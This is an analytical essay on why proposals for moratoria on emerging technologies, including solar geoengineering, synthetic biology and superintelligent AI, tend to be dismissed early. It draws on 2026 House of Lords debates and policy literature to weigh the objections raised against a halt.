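# Why moratoria and other radical proposals for emerging technologies are dismissed early in governance debates

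## What is a moratorium, and what does it mean to dismiss one early?

A moratorium on a technology is a halt to a defined activity, for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Scientists, campaigners and legislators have proposed moratoria on gene splicing, geoengineering and artificial intelligence, and governments often turn them down. In January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour member of the House of Lords, asked the British government what plans it had for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, talked about testing, existing regulators and investment in her reply and did not use the word "moratorium". Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) reproduces her speech from the official record.

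She never refused the proposal outright. Whether she dismissed it, and whether she did so too soon, depends on what kind of halt Lord Hunt had in mind and what a fair hearing would have involved.

### Kinds of halt

The word "moratorium" comes from Roman law, where an imperial edict could give a debtor more time to pay. In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, legal scholars Herzog and Parson (2016) define the modern version as a temporary or provisional prohibition of a specified activity. It differs from a ban, which has no built-in end. They compared twelve moratoria, from nuclear testing to human cloning, while earlier studies had used at most two cases. They describe any moratorium by its scope (what must stop), its actors (who adopts it and who must obey) and its termination conditions (what ends it).

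Moratoria on the same technology can differ widely, and solar geoengineering is an example. It would cool the planet by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space, for instance with a mist of reflective droplets in the upper atmosphere. Herzog and Parson found eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering, which also includes removing carbon dioxide from the air. All eighteen would stop large-scale deployment, but the strictest would suspend even the smallest field experiment, and some are vague enough to cover computer models. Parson had himself co-written a proposal with two thresholds. It would impose a moratorium above the upper one, permit research below the lower one, and leave the rules for anything in between to be decided later.

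In *Solar radiation modification*, the European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors recommended a narrow moratorium, covering only the use of the technology across Europe. *From moratorium to mandate*, by the Centre for Future Generations, notes that the same advice, issued in December 2024, left room for responsible research. The advisers also told the EU to argue for non-deployment in global negotiations, a position that could be reviewed every five years. Campaigners still objected that the package risked legitimising the technology, as EnviroNews Nigeria reported in *Civil society groups decry recommendations to EU on Solar Radiation Modification*.

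Those campaigners tend to want something closer to a ban. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, a proposed treaty backed by an open letter, would end public funding, outdoor experiments, patents, deployment and support in international institutions, with no end date. The patent commitment targets commerce, which matters more than it used to. The Centre for Future Generations describes a start-up that is raising tens of millions to develop patented methods, which it plans to sell to governments. A halt on sales alone would stop that company's business without affecting a university laboratory, while a halt on public funding would do roughly the reverse.

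"Pause" usually means a short, often voluntary moratorium, such as two years without outdoor tests, but people use the word loosely. In 2014 the US government announced a "funding pause" on certain experiments with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses that had no fixed length and was to last until officials adopted a new policy. That is a conditional halt, a moratorium that ends when something happens instead of on a set date. For climate engineering, the proposed exit conditions include agreed rules for research and adequate limits on the world's greenhouse-gas emissions. Governments could plausibly agree on rules within a few years, but adequate emissions limits might take many decades. If nobody can meet the exit condition, the moratorium becomes a ban. Herzog and Parson put one of their eighteen proposals on the boundary between a moratorium and a ban, and its sponsors used the two words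 interchangeably.

Relinquishment goes further than any of these because it covers knowledge as well as activity. Joy (2000), a co-founder of Sun Microsystems writing in *Wired* about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, defined it as limiting development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Joy's model was the United States' unilateral decision to stop developing biological weapons. For solar geoengineering, relinquishment would mean choosing not to learn how to do it, even through computer modelling.

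The same distinctions separate two British proposals of 2026. Lord Hunt asked about a moratorium on superintelligence. The bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September would prohibit developing, deploying or operating it, which is a ban, and the government called the bill the wrong approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. (The "AI moratorium" that the US Congress debated in 2025 was a halt on state laws about AI, not on AI.)

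### Why the purpose of a halt decides which objections apply

Herzog and Parson sort moratoria by purpose. A risk-management moratorium gives people time to study a poorly understood danger and build controls. Their best example is recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. The biologists doing the work chose to suspend the worrying experiments, sorted them by expected risk, adapted well-known containment methods, and resumed under enforceable guidelines that were later relaxed without mishap.

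A principled-conflict moratorium is a partial victory for people who think an activity is wrong regardless of its consequences. The de facto moratorium on fetal research is the only pure example among the twelve. Pure cases are rare because opponents who settle for less than a ban have usually had to recruit allies who worry about risk.

A bargaining moratorium removes the temptation to continue an activity that could disrupt negotiations. Nuclear powers suspended test explosions because a test by one of them could wreck talks that all of them wanted. In 2016, every nuclear-armed state except North Korea was still observing a test moratorium, although no treaty in force required it.

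A common objection to a moratorium is that the risk is smaller than people fear. If true, this defeats the case for a risk-management moratorium, which has no other purpose, but it has little bearing on a principled one. The International Whaling Commission's scientists repeatedly reported that hunters could take some species without driving them extinct, but this didn't resolve the dispute, because many opponents objected to killing whales at all. Some of those opponents then restated their objection as a criticism of the scientists' methods, which made a dispute mostly about principle look like one about risk.

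The objection that others will not stop is a serious one against a bargaining moratorium, which is worth little if one rival cheats. It has less force where a small field can police itself, as the gene splicers did. Herzog and Parson doubt that climate engineering is such a field, because its researchers are too many and too loosely connected, so states would have to take part. The complaint that a country would throw away its lead is strong against stopping alone, but it mostly doesn't apply to a bargaining moratorium, which is supposed to bind the rivals too.

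Another objection concerns scope, because the halt would block research that could show whether the technology is safe. The drafters of the recombinant DNA moratorium could avoid this problem fairly easily, since the main danger was a leak from the laboratory and people could improve containment without running the risky experiments. It is harder to avoid with solar geoengineering. Small outdoor tests pose almost no direct danger, but researchers can learn only part of what a planetary intervention would do from them, and each larger test adds new uncertainty as well as knowledge. Herzog and Parson conclude that a single fixed limit won't work for solar geoengineering and that the limits of any moratorium would need to be redrawn periodically.

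Most real proposals have more than one purpose. Lord Hunt talked about catastrophic risk, which calls for risk management, and about companies that race because their competitors do, which calls for a bargain. An official who responds only to the first concern leaves the second unanswered.

### Precaution, timing and entrenchment

The precautionary principle is the usual argument for acting before the evidence is in. In its weak form, which governments endorsed in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious harm. This leaves open which measures to take. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show that the technology is acceptably safe before going ahead. In practice, this is a conditional halt that ends once the developer has shown safety. Critics reply that a developer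 can never prove the absence of harm, so the halt would never end.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the precautionary principle. The EU's advisers judged that the uncertainties of deploying solar geoengineering were inconsistent with the principle and asked for a moratorium, as Climate Home News reported in *EU should push for global deal to curb solar geoengineering, advisors say*. In *Precaution and governance of emerging technologies*, Kaebnick and colleagues (2016) also argued for precaution with gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread themselves through a wild population. But they wanted "targeted but meaningful measures" against specific hazards, and a path towards possible release with "checkpoints, and off ramps rather than barricades". A government can therefore decline a moratorium without rejecting precaution. The principle can also support arguments both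 for and against the same technology. If a technology might reduce climate change, governments take a risk whether or not they use it, and Herzog and Parson expect the risk of not using it to matter more as the climate gets worse.

Moratoria are also hard to time because of the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, governments can still change its course but do not know its effects; by the time the effects are clear, its course is hard to change. David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) restates it for AI. The dilemma gives officials a reason to refuse a halt at either stage. Early on, they can say that the danger is speculative, and later that too much depends on the technology to stop it, so a proposal may never come at a time they consider right.

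A moratorium is one attempt to escape the dilemma by pausing a technology while people learn more about it. Whether this can work depends on whether they can learn the important things without doing the suspended activity, which is the question about scope raised above.

Entrenchment, the growth of investment, users and interests around a technology, makes the technology hard to change later. Researchers build careers on it, agencies develop routines, the public gets used to the idea, and firms that profit from it gain influence over the officials who are supposed to control it. The most plausible argument for halting research that is harmless in itself is that it could lead to entrenchment. Herzog and Parson took this argument seriously but found its strongest versions unconvincing for climate engineering, because states would make the key decisions and there would probably never be a private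 market for controlling the global climate. Ten years later, that reasoning looks a bit less safe, since a start-up plans to sell this service to governments. They did acknowledge that the best analogy for entrenchment in climate engineering was military contracting, where the state is the customer, and the start-up fits that analogy well. As one remedy short of a halt, they suggested building breakpoints into a research programme, so that it stops unless somebody explicitly decides to continue.

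### Four forms of dismissal, and how to recognise a fair one

Dismissing a radical option early means rejecting or omitting it before anyone has assessed it on the same terms as the milder options. A radical option is one that would stop, forbid or fundamentally redirect a technology. "Early" refers to the stage of assessment, not the date, so a committee that properly compares every option in its first month and then rules out a halt has not dismissed the halt early.

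The most visible form of dismissal is rejection with reasons. In the January debate, Lord Tarassenko said that, after talking with colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, he believed a moratorium would be unenforceable (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Because he gave a reason, those who disagree know they would have to show that a moratorium could be enforced.

When a proposal is left out rather than rejected, its supporters have less to argue against. On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) four guardrails on which Andy Burnham wanted international agreement: human control over AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. The list did not include a halt, although more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham in September to back Sobel's ban. In this case, the government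 had already stated its opposition. When an option is left out and there is no refusal anywhere, the outcome may be what political scientists call a nondecision, which is much harder to document.

Baroness Lloyd responded to the call for a moratorium by offering a milder measure in its place. She described the AI Security Institute's tests of more than 30 models as "the best way to proceed", and Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, reported that the government dismissed the call by citing its ambition to lead in AI. Offering a milder measure can be fair. Kaebnick and colleagues also did so, but they named the moratorium and explained why they preferred their own measures.

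Terms of reference can exclude a moratorium before the advisers meet. If a government asks how best to regulate the deployment of a technology, a panel that answers "don't deploy it" has gone outside its brief. The EU's geoengineering inquiry had more open terms. According to the Scientific Advice Mechanism, the Commission asked about the options for governing research and "potential deployment", which left the advisers free to recommend a moratorium, which they did. Open terms do not guarantee a broad answer. In Herzog and Parson's human cloning case, an expert panel had a mandate that covered both health and ethics, but it framed its report mainly around health risks to cloned people, which was not what most opponents objected to.

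An observer can tell early dismissal from a fair rejection mostly by checking whether the moratorium and competing proposals faced the same questions. In *The Science and Politics of Moratoria*, Ali asked what the alternatives to each of two technologies were, what a risk analysis of those alternatives showed, and whether institutions existed to monitor and enforce rules. He backed a moratorium on solar geoengineering, which had no governing body, and opposed one on deep-sea mining, which already had the International Seabed Authority and whose metals he thought batteries would need. His reasoning is specific enough that a critic could dispute his forecast of metal demand or his faith in the Authority. His support for one moratorium is also decent evidence that he had not ruled out moratoria in general.

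It also matters which version of the halt an official rejected. Rejecting a permanent ban on all research does not address a proposal for a five-year moratorium on deployment. Proponents share the blame when officials respond to the wrong version. Most of the eighteen climate engineering proposals did not say what benefit the moratorium would bring or how, and Lord Hunt's question gave neither a duration nor an exit condition. Without such details, no one can assess a halt on equal terms with a testing programme that has them.

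Judging proposals on equal terms would mean asking whether each of them can be enforced. Lord Tarassenko pointed out in the same speech that the AI Security Institute's safety testing relies on voluntary agreements with the companies. If a moratorium should be rejected because nobody can enforce it, then on the face of it so should the testing. A defender of the government could reasonably reply that incomplete testing still catches some dangerous models, whereas a halt that one rival ignores may give that rival the lead. That may well be right, but somebody has to make the comparison, and the minister did not make it in the speech.

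## What reasons do regulators and advisers give for saying no?

Officials and advisers who reject a halt give much the same few reasons for artificial intelligence as for solar geoengineering. Nearly all of these reasons came up in the House of Lords on 29 January 2026, when peers spent about an hour on Lord Hunt's question about an international moratorium on superintelligence. Ten peers spoke before the minister (Hansard, 2026). Five wanted to stop superintelligence in some form, and the other five thought a moratorium would not work, was out of reach for now, or was a bad idea. Each speaker had about four minutes, so most reasons got only a sentence or two of support.

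The table sorts the reasons by type of claim, because evidence can overturn a factual claim or a forecast but not a value judgment.

| Reason | Kind of claim | What would refute it | Which halts it counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could enforce or verify a halt | Factual claim | A workable way to detect cheating | Any halt that needs outside policing |
| Rivals would continue | Forecast | Rivals accepting the same limits | Mainly unilateral halts |
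| International agreement is out of reach | Forecast | Serious talks between the main powers | International halts |
| Existing regulators suffice | Factual claim | A grave harm outside their powers | Every halt |
| The threat is too uncertain or distant | Forecast, plus a judgment about tolerable risk | Signs that the danger is close | Halts that begin now, less so those with a later trigger |
| Nobody can define the banned thing | Factual claim | A definition that developers and inspectors can apply | Badly defined halts |
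| Society would lose the benefits | Forecast, plus a judgment about what the benefits are worth | Proof that the benefits come from work the halt allows | Broad, long or permanent halts |
| Safety research would suffer | Forecast | Research carrying on under a similar halt | Halts that cover research or have a vague scope |

### Enforcement and rivals

Lord Tarassenko said in one sentence that a moratorium would be unenforceable. Lord Markham, a Conservative, argued the point by comparison with nuclear weapons, which North Korea acquired even though they take massive infrastructure and enriched uranium and other countries can see the work going on. He thought superintelligence would take far fewer resources and be much easier to hide, so North Korea or even al-Qaeda might build it undetected. He also expected whoever built it first to win everything, so he worried more about those rivals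 than about the West.

How easy AI development would be to hide depends on what inspectors would look for. Three weeks earlier, in a debate on 8 January, Lord Goldsmith said that the most advanced AI needs state-of-the-art chips, which are made with a scarce supply of lithography machines and housed in massive data centres, and that governments could monitor or control development at each of these points (Hansard, 2026). If he is right, the al-Qaeda example looks weak, since a terrorist group could hardly fill a massive data centre with scarce chips without anyone noticing. A large state is a harder case because everyone would already know it had data centres, and inspectors would have to find out what the computers inside were doing.

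Chip controls also do less once a developer has released a model for anyone to download. The AI minister made this point in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, saying that openly distributed models "make it impossible to be an isolated island" (Narayan, 2026). So the enforcement objection is weaker against a halt on training the largest models than against a halt on using existing models.

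The opponents had the stronger case on this point, because nobody on Lord Hunt's side answered the objection during the debate. Lord Strasburger said that a moratorium would be hard to agree and even harder to enforce, but that there was no choice. Baroness Foster asked for "verifiable commitments" from the main AI-developing nations without saying how to verify them.

Their answers about rivals were weaker. Markham attacked "a one-sided moratorium", but Hunt had asked about an international one. Markham could reply that an international moratorium becomes one-sided as soon as somebody cheats, but that reply depends on his claim that cheating is easy to hide. Hunt and Foster both cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said at Davos the week before that he would back a pause if other companies and countries did the same. This committed him to little, because the condition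 is so hard to meet, but it does suggest that at least one company is racing partly because the others are.

Ministers relied more on the rivals argument as the year went on. In September the government rejected an emergency "kill switch" for dangerous AI. Blocking a model inside Britain would do little if the model remained available or others developed it elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He said no single country could pass such a law and that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it tried.

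Reynolds used this argument against a halt and also against a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026). If the argument is sound, it applies to almost any binding national rule for AI developers, so it gives no particular reason to prefer regulation to a moratorium. It may not be sound, though, and the Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Who is right depends on whether companies would rather accept British rules or give up British customers, a factual question that an interview can't settle. If the problem is that no country can act alone, the obvious remedy is an agreement between countries, which Hunt had asked for.

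### Whether other countries would agree

Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, called a moratorium "highly desirable" but did not think it possible in the short term. She said that while Donald Trump was president, the United States would not regulate AI development and would probably obstruct anyone who tried. Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer, also saw little chance of an international agreement, and did not want to suppress the technology anyway. Hunt himself admitted that these were "not exactly fertile times".

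Hunt and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, answered with precedents. Hunt mentioned a nuclear treaty of the 1980s, presumably the 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which over 98% of nations have ratified. Clement-Jones added the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and said incorrectly that every country had signed it within two years during the Cold War. Governments concluded the protocol in 1987 and it took effect in 1989, but not every country had ratified it until 2009.

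Even with the dates corrected, the precedents show only that hostile governments can agree to give up something dangerous, not that they could agree on AI. The earlier treaties covered missiles, which inspectors can count, and ozone-destroying chemicals, which were made by a fairly small number of companies that could sell substitutes. The United States also left the missile treaty in 2019, so an agreement may not outlast the politics that produced it. The treaties are a good reply to the claim that governments can't reach agreement in a tense decade, but they do little to answer doubts like Tarassenko's about whether an AI agreement could be enforced.

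Neville-Jones predicted that Washington would refuse a moratorium and, more broadly, that it would leave AI development alone. By December the broader prediction looked wrong. In September the White House did announce an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). But in October a presidential task force told AI companies to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), and by early December it had given leading developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) described the administration's approach as, in effect, approving models before release. None of these measures is a moratorium, so Neville-Jones may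 still be right that Washington would refuse one.

The British government no longer treats agreement as hopeless in general either. The guardrails that the Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November, which included human control of AI, were a proposal for an international agreement. The legislators who wrote to Burnham in September asked him to pursue such an agreement through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, as Stan reported, and Narayan said in October that AI would be a central focus of that presidency. The remaining objection is a narrower forecast that other countries would accept a principle of human control but refuse a halt. This is quite plausible. Clement-Jones conceded in January that the United States had already rejected moratoria. But the outcome depends partly on what Britain does, and if its government never proposes a halt because it expects others to refuse, it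 makes the forecast a little more likely to come true.

### What the minister argued

In arguing against a moratorium in January, Baroness Lloyd relied mainly on the AI Security Institute's testing of models, existing regulators and British leadership in AI. She did not say that a moratorium would be unenforceable, that rivals would ignore it or that Washington would block it.

She argued that regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use because they understand the risks in their own sectors. The data protection regulator had issued guidance on AI, the communications regulator Ofcom had published its strategy, and the financial regulator had announced a review. Clement-Jones had already objected that this approach fails with superintelligence, since a regulator can't supervise the use of something more intelligent than itself. The approach also doesn't address Hunt's question, which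 was about building superintelligence, because rules at the point of use apply only after somebody has built it.

In the 8 January debate Clement-Jones had asked another minister, Lord Leong, whether the approach gave developers of general-purpose AI a free pass. Leong answered that AI has several layers, from infrastructure to data to models, and that the government was still working out which layer to regulate. His answer means that the government had not yet decided whether its existing regulators were enough. Labour's manifesto had promised binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful models, as a peer reminded the government on 26 January in an exchange published by Westminster Brief. That promise implies that Labour did not think existing regulators were sufficient.

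Lloyd also argued that Britain's ambition to lead in developing and deploying AI was "the way that will keep us safest of all", because the country's resilience depended on being competitive and because it mattered who built the models and infrastructure. She then described more than £500 million for British start-ups and five zones for building data centres.

This argument has some merit, because a country with its own experts and computers can test other people's systems and has more say when governments write the rules. But it concerns Britain's position relative to other countries, and Hunt was worried about a system that nobody could control. Leong had said on 8 January that American companies were the main providers of the most advanced models. If one of those companies lost control of such a system, it isn't clear how five British data-centre zones would help. Like other arguments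 about losing a lead, this one counts against Britain stopping alone much more than against a halt that binds everyone.

Lloyd did answer questions that fitted her approach. She responded to Stevenson's doubts about whether Ofcom could cope by saying it had recruited expert online-safety teams. After Foster and Neville-Jones raised AI-assisted cyber attacks, Lloyd described a new code of practice. But when Tarassenko asked for a consultation on regulating general AI and for legal powers to test models, she said she could not speculate about legislation.

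The minister could not answer all ten speeches while closing a short debate, but she did not address the case for a moratorium, which was the question on the order paper. She did not mention the arms treaties, the Montreal Protocol or Clement-Jones's objection to regulating use, and she did not take up Foster's request that the government formally acknowledge the risk of extinction. Stevenson had asked her to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence, but she did not use this easy opening to reject the moratorium outright.

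### Too early to act, too vague to ban

Lloyd also said that nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, ten or twenty years. Lord Patel, an independent peer who said that "moratoriums will not work", thought that "the timelines are long". Tarassenko said that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, believed superintelligence was much closer than most people assumed, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, thought it was a long way off.

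Uncertainty of this kind is not in itself a reason to wait, because the danger could come soon. Strasburger said that reviews of expert opinion put the chance of an existential catastrophe at between 5% and 20%, and that even 1% would be unthinkable in aviation. His figures are experts' guesses, not accident statistics like those airlines have, but his argument holds as long as the chance is more than negligible. The remaining disagreement is about how much risk to accept for the benefits, which a better forecast wouldn't resolve.

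Hunt answered the "too early" objection by citing the Warnock committee. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to examine the ethics of human embryology. She proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep one alive for only about two days. Baroness Harding, who had raised the example on 26 January, had noted in the 8 January debate that the rule lasted 40 years. A government can evidently set a limit before anyone is able to reach it, and so before entrenchment makes that harder. Hunt added that the settled framework gave British embryology a competitive advantage.

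The comparison with Warnock supports a moratorium less than Hunt suggested. The 14-day rule let research proceed up to a limit that was easy to check. Harding was asking for a commission to work out an ethical framework, and Tarassenko supported her commission instead of a moratorium, so people on both sides of the debate were citing Warnock. The government did not take up the commission either. When Harding proposed it, the answer in Westminster Brief described the AI Security Institute's research without accepting or rejecting the proposal.

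Of the reasons for saying no, the claim that superintelligence is far away has become outdated the fastest. By 12 October, Narayan was telling an audience at Imperial College London that "we cross the threshold into the age of super intelligence". That may have been partly rhetoric, but the government opposed a ban in September and was still opposing new legislation in December, so its answer did not depend much on superintelligence being far away.

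In the same exchange on 26 January, the government said that people still disagreed about what superintelligence was and whether anyone could achieve it. Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, had argued on 8 January that without an internationally accepted definition of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches the full range of human abilities), regulation would always lag behind the technology.

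Tarassenko, who opposed the moratorium, took his definition of superintelligence from a Google DeepMind paper that ranks AI on five levels, from the abilities of an unskilled person at level 1 to outperforming every human at level 5. The paper also separates general AI from narrow AI, which does one kind of task. The definition is clear enough to show what Hunt wanted to stop, but a ban based on it would be hard to enforce, because a developer would find out that a system had reached level 5 only after building and testing it. A halt on development needs a limit that developers can identify before they exceed it, such as an amount of computing power or a score on a test.

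A ban can also be drafted too broadly. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Del Schlangen objected in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI for what tomorrow's AI might do* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If so, the sponsors could narrow the wording, so this is an objection to one bill more than to the idea of a halt. But a definition that exempts every current product might also exempt the system that comes just before superintelligence.

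### Lost benefits and lost research

Patel's main concern was medicine. He said scientists had worked out how proteins fold and now needed to learn quickly how proteins cause or prevent disease, which would require faster AI development. He expected similar benefits for energy and climate change.

Tarassenko had earlier counted AlphaFold, a narrow AI program for protein folding, as superhuman at its one task. He wasn't replying to Patel, but his point weakens this argument, because a moratorium on general superintelligence would not affect AlphaFold or its successors. Patel's argument works only if the cures depend on general systems beyond today's. They may, but his example doesn't show that they do.

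Adam Thierer, an American technology-policy analyst, made a broader version of the argument in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). He thinks governments should permit new technology by default, unless someone shows that it is harmful. His main reason is that people learn what is wrong with a technology, and how to fix it, mostly by using it, so a ban that prevents accidents also prevents people from learning from them. He also argues that rules written in advance tend to address harms that never happen and miss those that do. The benefits lost to a ban are easy to overlook, he adds, because the products that would have provided them never appear. Thierer would rely instead on remedies after the fact, such as lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law.

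All of this assumes that people can recover from the mistakes they learn from. Thierer accepts this, and would allow the strictest precautions where a harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, among other conditions. He puts autonomous weapons in that class. Hunt's supporters would say that superintelligence obviously belongs there too. Thierer would probably answer that hypothesising a risk isn't enough, since he wants critics to prove it with a cost-benefit analysis. They can hardly do that for a system that doesn't exist yet. Critics have as much trouble proving danger under Thierer's default as developers have proving safety under strong precaution. Evidence can justify an exception for a particular technology, but it can't show that the default is right, because who should carry the burden of proof is a value judgment.

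Nobody in the Lords pressed the argument that a halt would block safety research. Stevenson came closest when he said that inquiry and discovery were deeply ingrained in the human psyche, but he was defending curiosity in general. The argument is much better developed for solar geoengineering, in Just Security's *Why a Global "Moratorium" on Solar Radiation Management Deployment Should Get a Chilly Reception*. The article starts from the premises, shared by many supporters of a moratorium, that research is urgent and deployment would be premature.

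Its first objection is that governments would struggle to agree on terms because they want a moratorium for different reasons. Some hope to prevent solar geoengineering for good, some want time to write rules, and others want to reassure the public so that research can go ahead. Those hoping to prevent it would make the moratorium as hard to lift as possible, while those who want research would prefer a short fixed term. Even if governments reached a deal, countries that wanted to keep the option of deployment could insist on weak terms or stay out. The moratorium would then mainly constrain people who were already behaving responsibly.

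The article also argues that a moratorium would be hard to end, and gives two examples of halts that grew beyond their original terms. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity invited governments to consider guidance against geoengineering, with an exception for some small-scale research. People now often describe this non-binding invitation as a moratorium. The 1982 whaling pause was supposed to last until scientists had assessed whale stocks, but it became a ban in practice. Two examples don't establish a rule, and the recombinant DNA moratorium ended much as intended. The article also acknowledges that a time limit might help, so the objection applies mainly to halts with vague conditions for ending them.

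Research could suffer even if the moratorium explicitly allowed it. The word "moratorium" suggests that an activity is undesirable as well as postponed, which might put off funders and scientists or push some of the work out of public view. Negotiations would also take years, and merely opening them might imply that serious research should wait for the result. These are reasonable forecasts, but according to the article, a moratorium could instead make research more acceptable. A clear threshold below which research may continue, like the one in the proposal Parson co-wrote, would address part of this concern.

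Instead of a moratorium, the article recommends that governments, scientists and funders declare deployment premature, and that countries run open research programmes with environmental assessments and a public register of projects. It concedes that this would not stop an irresponsible state, "but neither would a moratorium or anything else", which removes one of its own reasons for preferring a declaration. It also criticises moratoria because nobody could agree on when deployment would stop being premature, yet counts it as an advantage that a declaration leaves this unspecified. Its remaining argument is that a declaration is quicker, needs no treaty and can endorse research openly, which is a decent case for trying it first.

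### Reasons that pull against each other

Some of these reasons are hard to reconcile. On 3 February Lord Ranger, a Conservative, told the Lords that most experts expected artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, "if at all", and also that Britain was in "a global battle" over AI, according to Hansard (2026). He could reasonably believe both, since the battle he described was about small companies winning business today. The conflict was sharper in the January debate, when Patel said that the timelines were long and Markham said that whoever reached superintelligence first would take everything. If superintelligence is decades away, a five-year halt gives a rival fairly little, because nobody would have reached it in that time. Someone could defend both claims by arguing that a lead builds up slowly, so lost years matter even for a distant goal. But safety rules may take just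 as long to develop, so the same reasoning supports starting on them early.

Two reasons for rejecting a halt are that rivals would continue and that international agreement is out of reach. If true, the first makes stopping alone pointless and the second means countries can't stop together, so an official who establishes both has ruled out every halt that depends on what rivals do. But each claim needs its own evidence, and Reynolds's remark that no single country could pass an AI law supports only the claim about acting alone. Burnham had called for international agreement less than a week earlier.

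The government's statements over the year are harder to reconcile. In January Lloyd said that existing British regulators were best placed to understand AI's risks in their sectors. In December Reynolds said that a British law could not deal with the most advanced AI. Both may be true if regulators handle the uses of AI in Britain and nobody in Britain handles its development, but that is the gap Clement-Jones had complained about. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". It had opposed a ban that same month, and Reynolds opposed mandatory testing in December.

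Lloyd had also said that Britain could be safe by leading in AI, but Reynolds said it might lose access to other countries' models if it regulated them. According to a Guardian report cited by Constantin, officials feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created. If that fear is justified, the voluntary testing that Lloyd praised gives the government a reason not to regulate the companies whose models the institute tests.

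## How does a risk come to be described as controllable?

Baroness Lloyd could offer testing and existing regulators in place of a moratorium only because she treated superintelligence as a danger they could control. Advisers usually reach that position by small steps, most of them sensible. They narrow a broad concern, such as whether anyone should build new forms of life, to harms that can be measured. They compare those harms with hazards that regulators already handle, and assign the new ones to the same agencies. They promise to keep watching for anything they missed, and then present the package as a middle way between recklessness and a halt.

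The Royal Society took roughly these steps with nanotechnology in 2004, but they are easier to follow in an American inquiry into synthetic biology, the attempt to design organisms with standard engineering methods.

### From "creating life" to identified risks

On 20 May 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced that its scientists had built a complete bacterial genome from chemicals and put it into a cell of another species, where it copied itself. Within hours people were arguing about whether the scientists had created life. The same day, President Obama gave the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues six months to study synthetic biology. The commission published its report, *New Directions* (2010), in December.

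Obama asked for "any actions" the government should take, which could include a moratorium. But the actions were meant to "ensure that America reaps the benefits of this developing field of science" while setting ethical boundaries and "minimizing identified risks". This wording made it awkward to recommend giving up the benefits, and it did not cover risks that nobody had identified yet. Obama also asked about "potential" risks, however, so his request biased the inquiry but did not determine its result.

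The commission began its deliberations with the benefits, reasoning that no risk is worth taking without them. It dealt with the worry about creating life mostly by correcting the facts. The institute's genome was a variant of one that already existed in nature, and it needed a living cell to work in. These corrections rebut the claim that scientists had created life in May 2010, but they don't settle whether scientists should try. The commission noted that many moral objections concerned things the field could not yet do, and it recommended revisiting them periodically. It also discouraged phrases such as "playing God" and proposed an independent body to fact-check claims about the science.

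The narrowing was only partial, since the commission also discussed lost jobs, the land that biofuel crops would need, and who would bear the risks. But its technical safeguards mainly dealt with organisms escaping and people misusing them, which are the concerns a laboratory inspector could do something about.

### The middle way

The commission's options ranged from letting the field proceed without limits to halting or substantially slowing it until risks could be identified and mitigated. It associated the halt with the precautionary principle and contrasted this with the "proactionary" principle, which treats a new technology as safe until someone shows otherwise. It called the extreme version of the precautionary approach "overly wary" and that of the proactionary approach "irresponsibly brazen". It instead recommended "prudent vigilance", which meant assessing likely benefits and risks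 before and after a project starts, continuing to do so as the technology spreads, and having ways to limit its use when necessary.

Whether a position looks moderate depends on the alternatives presented with it. The commission first listed a halt that would last until risks had been dealt with, but on the next page it rejected one that would last until *all* risks had been dealt with. Nobody could meet that second condition, so almost any alternative looks moderate beside it. The commission's options did not include a halt with a fixed term or one limited to releasing organisms into the open. The commission did want a risk assessment before each release, which works a bit like a conditional halt on individual projects, but it allowed exceptions for emergencies and for products substantially equivalent to ones already approved.

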